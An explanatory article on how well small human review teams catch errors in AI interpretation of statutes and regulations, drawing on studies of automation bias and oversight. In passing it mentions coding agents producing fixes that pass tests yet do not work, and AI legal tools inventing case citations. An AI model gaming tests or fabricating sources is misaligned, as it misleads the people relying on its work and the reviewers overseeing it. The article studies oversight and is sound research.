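# Can a Small Team of Human Reviewers Catch AI Errors in Legal and Regulatory Interpretation?

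## How AI reads law for compliance work, and what a review layer does

Regulatory compliance means working out which laws apply to an organisation, what they require, and whether the organisation meets those requirements. Lawyers and compliance officers have traditionally done this by reading, and there is now a lot to read. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 regulatory events across 190 countries in 2022. Enhesa, a company that follows regulatory changes for businesses, tracked 22,000 regulatory changes in 2025 (Wright, 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*). Many organisations now give part of the reading to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise a document or answer questions about it, and a few people then check the output.

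Using AI for compliance work is already common in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 63% of the firms furthest along with AI were using or piloting it for regulatory compliance, compared with 34% of the rest. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the US brokerage regulator's 2026 oversight report, lists summarising and extracting information from text as the top use of generative AI among member firms. FINRA also names "incorrect interpretation of rules, regulations or policies" as a risk and says firms may want to consider human review of outputs.

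In the survey Wright describes, 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Teams that skip checks are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). This is a correlation, and teams that don't check their AI's output may well be careless in other ways too.

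### From a published rule to a company's policy

A real provision makes the process easier to follow. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, discuss section 1423 of Vermont's statutes, on who can get "extended benefits", the extra weeks of unemployment pay available after regular benefits run out. Its main parts come to this:

- The claimant must be an "exhaustee", a term that section 1421 defines.
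- For benefit years that began between 3 January 1988 and 6 March 1993, the claimant's total wages had to be at least 1.5 times the wages of the best quarter.
- For benefit years that began on or after 7 March 1993, total wages must exceed 40 times the claimant's weekly benefit.
- A claimant who files from another state gets nothing for any week in which that state has no extended benefit period running. The first two weeks are an exception.

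Suppose a payroll company has a manual on unemployment pay in every state and uses AI to keep it consistent with the law.

The work starts when a legislature or agency publishes or amends a rule, and the system has to detect the change. A system that Guo and colleagues built for a financial institution pulls new documents every night from the US securities regulator and the EU's law database, and a new provision typically takes 18 hours to reach its index. The simplest source of error is an outdated copy of the law. If the system used a version of the Vermont code that predates the 40-times test, it would give the old test with an accurate quotation and citation.

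Next, the system has to find the relevant text. Most legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches source documents and the model writes its answer from them. According to *CTRAG* (2026), RAG is attractive for compliance work because the answer rests on documents and not only on what the model learned in training. The software usually selects passages by scoring how closely they resemble the question. Guo and colleagues weight similarity of meaning at 70% and shared keywords at 30%, keep the five best passages, and reorder them using a map of the cross-references among 12,847 provisions.

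The Vermont rule shows why such a map is useful. The definition of "exhaustee" is in a different section, 1421, and a question about wages may not resemble it. *GraphCompliance* (2025) notes that reading a regulation can depend on hierarchy, scope, definitions, conditions, exceptions and cross-references, so a search for similar wording will not find everything a judgment needs. If the search misses section 1421, the model may guess at the meaning of the term. That can produce an error of commission, a wrong statement that a reviewer could in principle check against the statute. If the search misses section 1423, the answer lacks a rule it should contain, which is an error of omission, and the reviewer has no citation to open.

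The system turns each sentence of the retrieved text into a record of who must do what, under which condition, and where the rule comes from. Guo and colleagues' system also sorts sentences into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and recommendations, because "shall" and "should" have different consequences. For Vermont, a good record would tie the 40-times test to benefit years from March 1993 onwards. Without that condition, the database would hold two wage tests that look equally valid. A system can also record the wrong action. Afane and colleagues tested a research tool called STARA on a Michigan provision that lets the state share information with the federal food stamp programme. STARA misclassified it as authority to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment pay.

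A system must also work out whom the rule covers and when. Take an invented claimant who earned $16,000 in total, $12,000 of it in the best quarter, and whose weekly benefit is $350. The claimant fails the expired test, which requires $18,000, but passes the current one, which requires more than $14,000. Misreading the date would therefore deny money to someone who qualifies on wages. The exception is just as easy to misapply. A claimant who has moved to a state with no extended benefit period gets two weeks of extended benefits, but a system could plausibly report none or the full number. Afane and colleagues give a similar case from Utah, where the agency may not recover its legal costs if an overpayment was its own mistake. The claimant still owes the full overpayment, though a hasty reader could think the rule forgives it.

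Finally, the system compares the duties with the company's own policies or answers a user's question. In Guo and colleagues' version, software scores how well each duty matches the internal clauses, allowing for different names for the same thing (a "credit institution" in the rule may be a "bank" in the policy). A language model then labels the result compliant, a partial gap or a full gap. An earlier mistake can reappear at this step. If the payroll company's manual still contains the expired 1.5-times test, the model would label it compliant, because it matches the wording still printed in the Vermont statute.

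Errors in early steps can also cause errors in later ones. When Guo and colleagues ran their whole pipeline on 150 documents, extraction errors carried through to the gap analysis in 12.3% of cases. Someone who sees only the final label doesn't see any faulty premise behind it, which may be three steps back.

A statutory survey compares the law of many jurisdictions on the same point, such as which US states forgive overpayments caused by agency error. The US Department of Labor publishes one on unemployment insurance every year. It covers more than 101 features of state law, and Afane and colleagues report that it takes teams of federal attorneys over six months. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, assembled the codes that a survey of all fifty states would draw on and got 1.8 million sections and 488 million words. A reviewer of an AI-written fifty-state survey has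 to check fifty answers to each question, each based on a different statute drafted in its own way.

Surveys also show the need to define an error before counting errors. Michigan and Indiana both keep old benefit formulas in their codes for historical reference. Saying that either state has one of these old formulas is an error if the question is about the law in force, as it nearly always is in compliance work, but not if it is about the law as printed.

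### Three ways to arrange the review

A thin review layer is a small number of people who check the output of an AI system that produces far more than they could themselves. The ratio of reviewers to output varies a lot, and so does what the reviewers are supposed to check. Guo and colleagues' deployment is a useful example because its plan includes all three usual arrangements.

In the simplest review arrangement, a person approves every output before anyone uses it. The institution started this way. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the system processed 9,847 regulatory updates, and 12 analysts reviewed everything it produced, or about 820 updates each. The AI and full review together cost $48,200 a month, compared with $45,000 for doing the work by hand, because the institution now paid for computers and still paid for most of the analysts' time.

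That gives a firm an obvious reason to have people review only the outputs that a rule has flagged. The plan for full production, targeted for early 2027, limits human review to findings that the system grades critical or major. Guo and colleagues project a monthly cost of $20,200, including $9,000 for analysts. A flag can be based on severity, the model's confidence, or a known source of difficulty. During the trial, for instance, analysts had to review every document under Basel III, the international bank capital standard, because its nested cross-references gave the system the most difficulty. This approach is weak because the flag often comes from the same system that made the mistake. If the AI misreads a serious duty as a minor one, the finding gets a low grade and no one reviews it.

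In the third arrangement, outputs go into use and someone checks a sample afterwards. Guo and colleagues plan to audit a random 5% of the low-severity outputs, alongside the review of the serious ones. This is a weak way to catch individual mistakes, since nobody reads the other 95%. Its main value is that a random sample gives an estimate of how often the unread outputs are wrong.

### Counting the errors that escape

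Four quantities describe any of these arrangements. The *error rate* is the share of AI outputs that contain a mistake before anyone reviews them. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that a person looks at. Among those outputs, the *catch rate* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct ones that the reviewer marks as wrong. It helps to keep coverage and catch rate separate, because a reviewer who opens every output and clicks "approve" without reading it has 100% coverage and a catch rate of zero.

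An *escaped error* is a mistake that is still there when someone uses the output. Multiply the number of outputs by the error rate and you have the number of wrong outputs. Reviewers look at some fraction of those (coverage) and catch some fraction of what they look at (the catch rate). The rest escape:

**escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)**

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones they look at. That makes 500 errors. If reviewers look at everything, 500 × (1 − 1 × 0.7) = 150 escape. If they look at a random 10%, 500 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 465 escape.

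The second figure assumes that reviewers check the outputs before anyone acts on them. If they check afterwards, people have already acted on the 35 errors the reviewers catch, and all 500 have escaped in the strict sense.

Flagging needs one adjustment. The formula treats reviewers as equally likely to look at a wrong output and a right one, which holds for full review and for random samples. A flag is supposed to break that pattern, so the coverage that matters is the share of the *wrong* outputs that the flag sends to a person. Suppose it picks out 10% of the outputs and those happen to contain 60% of the errors:

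| Arrangement (invented figures) | Outputs read | Wrong outputs among them | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10,000 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Random 10%, before use | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 465 |
| Flagged 10%, holding 60% of errors | 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 290 |

With a good flag, reviewers catch six times as many errors as they would with a random sample, for the same amount of reading. If the flag is no better than chance, the result is 465, the same as with the random sample.

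Coverage and catch rate are multiplied together, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. With a random 10% check, even perfect reviewers would leave 450 errors. At that coverage, reducing the AI's error rate helps much more than improving the reviewers, but the rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% before the 10% check left as few errors as full review does at 5%. The formula also assumes a fixed catch rate, but a team that reads ten times as much may well read less carefully.

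The formula leaves out false alarms, which still create work for someone. Under full review, the team reads 9,500 correct outputs. If reviewers wrongly reject 4% of them, they send back 380 correct outputs along with the 350 real errors they catch, so more than half of what they send back was correct.

The count also covers only mistakes in what the system produced. During the four-month trial, the institution's staff kept doing the compliance work by hand alongside the system and found 47 gaps it had missed, 14 of them critical or major. A careful reviewer might have noticed a policy that the system wrongly marked compliant. But when the system had never extracted a duty, there was no output to review, and someone had to read the regulation itself to find the gap.

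## Four views on whether a small review team is enough

A company deciding how many reviewers it needs has to guess what share of the AI's errors they will catch, and informed guesses vary widely. Some researchers think a few experts can check a great deal of work if the software shows them where to look. Others think reviewers in a real office mostly approve what they see and take the blame when it turns out to be wrong. Many lawyers consider the guess irrelevant because whoever signs the work must check all of it anyway. Some academics would rather measure how many errors reviewers catch than guess.

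### Citations make checking quicker than searching

The case for a small team starts from the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. Someone asks an AI whether the maze has a path from entrance to exit, and it answers yes. With only that answer, the person must solve the maze themselves, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

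Fok and Weld use this to explain why AI explanations have so often failed to improve people's decisions. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the software highlights a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, the person can confirm the answer from that sentence. If someone asks whether a film review is favourable and the software highlights the enthusiastic phrases, the person still has to read the rest, because the critic may have disliked the film overall.

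Much statutory work resembles the Einstein question. Anyone who wants Vermont's current wage test for extended benefits can read the 40-times sentence in section 1423 much faster than they can find it in the state code.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, apply the same principle to court work. A default judgment is a ruling a creditor can win when the debtor never responds. Staff at the Los Angeles court must check each request against a list of statutory requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time, and the evidence may be anywhere in some 55 pages of filings. The tool splits each requirement into smaller questions, picks out relevant quotes and tables, verifies them, and then writes a recommendation. The user sees the recommendation along with the highlighted passage in the original PDF, and staff attorneys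 and judges keep the final decision. A controlled trial with law students favoured the tool.

This is an argument for experts in particular. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one. Someone who has read unemployment statutes for years will notice the word "exhaustee" and look for its definition. Fok and Weld also think that a citation that gets the reader most of the way to verifying an answer could save enough effort to be worth having.

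Fok and Weld also acknowledge limits to the maze comparison. If the path on the screen runs through a wall, the AI has failed to prove its answer, but a good path may still exist. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

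Many legal questions are like this, because a provision settles the matter only if no exception, amendment or more specific rule displaces it. A citation to Vermont's expired 1.5-times test would pass a quick check, and the reviewer would catch the mistake only by reading further. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation comes with the answer.

### Review can be a formality that protects the system

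*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that they require something people can't do. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff can make. It then asks staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which Green considers harder than making the predictions themselves. Green also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

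Green thinks human review does harm as well as wasting money, because the presence of a reviewer makes people comfortable with a tool they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because, the court said, the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can't change a sentence is useless, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have worried about its quality instead of relying on judges to correct it.

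Green finds the same double argument at the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. A compliance department could easily do the same, telling the board that the AI is good enough to replace most of the team and telling the regulator not to worry about the AI because the team checks everything.

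Working conditions make this worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which reviewers had formal power but little chance to use it. Better citations wouldn't have helped much in two of them, Australia's Robodebt scheme and a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management pushed for volume and many employees processed them without proper review. In Poland, advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

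*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame can fall on a human operator when such a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the summary by EPIC, a body that promotes ethnography. Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In compliance work, the blame would fall on the analyst who gave final approval to a misread duty, even though other people chose the search index, workload and deadlines.

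Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores, face matches and other predictions about people, where the reviewer can't look up the right answer as a reviewer of statutory work often can. Fok and Weld discuss several of the same experiments and conclude more narrowly that people did badly because nothing on the screen let them verify the answer. This is a fair reply about reviewers' ability, but it doesn't address the point about Robodebt, where the problem was what managers rewarded.

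### Whoever signs must verify everything

Many lawyers judge review by the duty owed to each client rather than by the catch rate. A client who relies on a signed opinion that is wrong isn't helped by the firm's other ninety-nine opinions being correct. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) is similarly strict about lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for citing invented cases, and treats the AI's failure in each documented case as the trigger for a deeper ethical failure by a person. The lawyers often said they hadn't known that an AI could make things up, or had mistaken it for a curated database such as Westlaw. The paper's central argument is that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, which makes ignorance a poor excuse.

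Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of using AI is often negligible for lawyers, because every gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand. Yuvaraj attributes this need to AI's lack of transparency and of any connection to reality, and to lawyers' overriding duties of honesty, integrity and candour to the court.

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer needs five hours to write a memo without AI. The AI drafts it in ten minutes, but the lawyer then spends four and a half hours opening every source and testing every inference, so the firm saves only twenty minutes. Guo and colleagues' deployment did slightly worse during its trial, when it cost more than the manual work.

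In The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*, Yuvaraj argues that checking should grow along with the savings from AI, because the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) includes Yuvaraj's example from outside the courtroom: Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that allegedly contained AI-generated mistakes.

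Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that it rests on no new empirical evidence. The hypothesis holds only if checking takes roughly as much effort as the work the AI replaces. Checking takes far less effort in Fok and Weld's maze example, and when a lawyer looks up whether a cited statute exists. The hypothesis is more convincing for errors of omission. To be certain that the AI hasn't missed a provision, a lawyer has to repeat the search, which cancels out the time saved.

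This duty is hard to meet with a small review team. A team that must read and verify every output can stay small only if there are few outputs or each check is very quick.

### Treat errors as rates and measure them

Human reviewers also miss errors. Worledge and colleagues audited debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted default judgment after staff reviewed them without the AI tool, and found some that the court should have refused outright. If expert review also lets errors through, it is more useful to compare an AI system and a few reviewers with the old arrangement than to ask whether the new system is free of error. That requires measuring the rate of missed errors under both.

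There is little public information on how well the commonly used legal AI systems perform, a problem that Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a lack of "legibility" in *There is no free benchmark*. Daniel Ho, one of the co-authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little" about these systems' performance and the kinds of mistakes they make. The proposed remedy is public benchmarks, which test different systems on the same tasks. Guha and colleagues' model for a well-funded version is facial recognition, which the US standards institute NIST has tested since 1994, using private data so that vendors can't tailor their products to the test. They also think the legal profession has a bad habit of measuring process and effort, such as hours spent, and paying less attention to whether the result was any good.

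Benchmark numbers can also mislead. Paxton AI, a legal software company, advertised accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the benchmark's task was so easy that a program that only counts words could get nearly everything right. An academic study found hallucinations in a Thomson Reuters research tool at more than three times the error rate the company reported from its own tests. Outsiders couldn't tell why, because the company hadn't published its test questions.

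Law is also hard to benchmark because the right answer depends on place and date. Guha and colleagues note that a proper test of eviction advice might need new questions for every county, every year. It is also unclear who should do the testing. Vendors have the money and skill but want flattering results, academics often can't get access to the products, and law firms may prefer not to share what they learn with competitors.

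Some people would have software do part of the checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adapts a method from mathematics, in which a language model proposes a proof and a separate program checks each step. In the legal version, the model would express its argument in a formal language and a checker would block anything that failed. An unreliable model would then be acceptable as long as the checker was reliable. This suits the arithmetic in Vermont's wage test very well. It is less clear how it would help with the meaning of "exhaustee", because someone has to translate the statute into the formal language first, and they can misinterpret the law in a translation just as they can in a summary. *Closing the Loop* also sets a stricter standard than most of those who want to measure errors, because it requires provable guarantees rather than just high accuracy.

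### Williams on process in place of evidence

In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), Williams explains why legal institutions have so few of these measurements. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, reviewed the rules, policies, bar association reports and training materials on AI in the state's courts. The wording varies, but lawyers are expected to understand the tool, verify its output in proportion to the risk, and certify that they have done so. Williams argues that these expectations amount to appropriate reliance, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

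To do that, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams finds that existing studies measure only how often particular tools make errors at particular times, not how serious the errors are or how easy they are to detect.

The New York documents repeatedly call for this evidence. One set of training materials, for example, tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Williams says that when institutions can't find the evidence, they prescribe procedures instead. They write policies, run private pilots, require human review and training, and recommend specialists, although specialists have no settled body of knowledge to draw on. Some tell each office to measure its own error rate, so legal aid groups with little money are left to do research that nobody else has done.

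These procedures leave records that are easy to mistake for evidence that the review works. Suppose a compliance team accepts 98% of the AI's outputs on first review. Williams points out that a high acceptance rate may mean the tool is reliable or the reviewer is lenient, and the rate alone can't show which. Similarly, a signature shows that someone has taken responsibility for a document, but not that they were right to rely on the AI. Official approval of a tool may also mean less than it seems to. In the New York courts, it means that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

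Williams's main example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case from Mississippi decided in June 2026. A law firm had a written policy that required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification this tool and this task needed. That seems a little generous to the lawyer. An error rate wouldn't have helped someone who didn't check the output, and Yuvaraj could fairly cite the same case as a plain breach of duty. Williams's wider argument doesn't depend on this case, though, because a firm with a policy, a training course and a signature on every page still doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

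Williams is sceptical about simple statistical fixes too. Courts have long accepted software that sorts documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant, because experts can label a sample and estimate how much the software missed. A generated brief is a single piece of writing, and one invented case in it is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of a document pile. I think much compliance work falls in between.

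A system that labels thousands of regulatory updates as compliant or not produces similar judgments that can be counted, while a memo on a new question is more like the brief.

### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors aggregate results and redesigns the system. It adds a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual obligations. Citations help with real-time oversight and error rates help with systemic oversight, so a company can show its reviewers the source text, make a named person responsible for important outputs, and audit the rest.

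The pessimists and the measurers agree more than they appear to. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and Williams asks nearly the same of the courts. Green would also let a well-tested algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The EDPS wants human oversight to complement a sound system rather than compensate for a bad one.

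The views conflict over whether any outputs can go unread. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is clearly sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would therefore judge the reviewer's strategy rather than the outcome of each case. Someone who manages errors as rates can accept that reasoning and leave low-risk outputs unread if the error rate is low enough, but someone who believes a professional must verify every output can do neither, however low the rate is.

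### The questions that divide them

Part of that conflict is about values, but most of the rest turns on facts:

- How many errors do people catch? Green expects reviewers to do badly. Worledge and colleagues expect them to do much better when each recommendation comes with its source.
- Can a reviewer see a legal error at all? An invented case is easy to look up, whereas a missed exception may leave no trace in the output.
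- How much can one person check? A small team is cheap only if its catch rate holds up as the volume grows.
- Does the design of the review help? Green accepts that people may do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer, but doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem.
- What does a clean audit sample prove? Anyone who leaves most outputs unread is relying on the sample to reveal errors in the rest, including errors that the auditor may also find hard to see.
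- Who answers for the misses? Yuvaraj looks to the lawyer who relied on the AI, while Green looks to the leaders and vendors who chose and built the system. What courts and regulators actually do will affect how much care each of them takes.

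## How often people catch errors in automated output

Psychologists were measuring how well people check machines long before language models existed. Much of the early work used simulated cockpits, because flights were becoming more automated and researchers worried that pilots would stop watching the instruments. Although none of the participants read statutes, the experiments are useful for compliance work because some isolate the effect of a single factor, such as the machine's reliability or whether the person has other tasks.

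### Simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that dependable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected any fault it detected. If the system missed a fault, the volunteer had to notice it and press a key.

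*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults worked with a computer to catch faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and each lasted ten seconds if nobody fixed it. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 for some people, always caught nine for others, and alternated between the two levels for the rest. People whose computer alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The others caught far fewer, and the gap grew as the experiment went on.

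When the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 faults or nine. People apparently relaxed because its performance was steady, even when it was mediocre. The effect appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability.

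These experiments had no group that worked without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a group, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a similar simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Of the six unannounced events, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, or 3%, while students with it missed 2.44, or 41%.

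The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen and the experimenters had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always accurate. On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid helped enough on ordinary events to make up for the errors it caused. A compliance department using AI could easily have the same result, with fewer mistakes in total but a poor chance of catching the ones the AI makes.

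### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine is a closer comparison because clinicians are trained professionals who often interpret evidence rather than react to a light. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four experiments in which clinicians worked either with wrong computer output or without the computer. Three involved heart traces, and in the fourth, nurses checked drug orders for mistakes.

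Clinicians were wrong in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with the computer, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Bad advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a pooled estimate of 26% (95% confidence interval, 11% to 44%).

The 42% matters as much as the 26%. Clinicians caught fewer than half of the computer's errors, but they would have got many of those cases wrong on their own. The computer's influence explains about 12 percentage points of the errors they missed, and the difficulty of the work explains the rest. If a legal team's reviewers catch only half of the AI's errors, the team should therefore ask how the same people would have answered the same questions without the AI.

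Goddard also reports that in four studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after using a computer in 6% to 11% of cases. The computers still helped overall in at least two of these studies. In one, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists were much less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the result as the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion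 was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

This compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Some may also have rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong rating. Still, experts who could see the image got more than half of these cases wrong.

Experience made a similar difference in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, in which doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with made-up AI advice. The researchers calculated an automation bias score, where anything above 1 means that the AI led people towards wrong diagnoses. Students scored 1.4, and the score fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for doctors with 11 years or more.

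Clinicians sometimes catch most of a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Clinicians caught about three quarters of the errors, but they accepted the wrong label in the rest, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of all cases. Goddard describes a study of image-reading software in which the computer's false alarms did no harm because they appeared where a person wouldn't have suspected anything. Mistakes unlike those a human would make seem easier to dismiss. Language models' legal errors may therefore be harder to catch, because they often read like the work of a competent junior lawyer.

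Physicians follow wrong advice from language models too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations. If the entire difference came from the three altered cases, the first group scored more than 20 percentage points lower on those cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, concludes from the trial that a model can systematically shape a practitioner's judgment even when the model is wrong.

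### Checking chatbots and coding agents

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people with no legal training four difficult questions each: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. People guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four.

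People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model started out wrong, a catch rate of 38%. This rate overstates how well they caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant misread the buttons, learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or broke the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, questioning the model exposed a contradiction or helped the participant work out the answer.

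In a second experiment, people could research GPT-4's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers after doing so, including the wrong ones. This happened even to those who also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims.

The best evidence on people checking more recent AI comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs. Some tasks contained a silent defect, a mistake that produces no error message. In one, the agent mishandled refunds when calculating a running total from a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. A participant had to notice this, correct the logic and verify the new version. People resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some failed even after seeing evidence that revealed the mistake.

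This test is stricter than most because spotting the defect wasn't enough. It also resembles compliance work more than a cockpit task does. Misapplying a refund rule is much like misapplying a statutory exception, and in both cases the agent's output looks complete.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly use coding agents and found that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some of the developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, although other researchers have documented agents' fixes that pass the tests and still don't work. The equivalent in statutory work would be approving an answer because the link in its citation opens and the quotation matches the source.

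The largest experiment in this group concerned unfairness rather than factual error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

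That result is discouraging, but the professionals' task may have been close to impossible. A single rejection can look reasonable, and the discrimination shows only when someone compares many decisions. Some statutory errors are also hard to detect from one case. If an AI consistently reads "employee" too narrowly, each answer may be plausible by itself.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

AI systems make fewer mistakes than they used to, and this could make the remaining ones harder to catch. The classic evidence comes from a 2005 experiment without automation, in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people who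 rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

If reviewers of AI output behaved in the same way, a better AI would lower their catch rate. It would still be a better AI. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 outputs and miss errors at exactly the rates in the 2005 experiment:

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs | Miss rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 4,650 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 840 | 160 |
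| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |

As the error rate falls, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors escape overall. The review also becomes less valuable, since at a 1% error rate the team reads 10,000 outputs to catch 70 mistakes.

The effect is less certain for AI output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* treats it as established that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians even less able to detect the remaining failures. But Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between how well people monitored a computer that missed two faults in 16 and one that missed seven. Both failure rates are high, though, and the same researchers suspected that complacency could still be a problem with automation that was 99% reliable.

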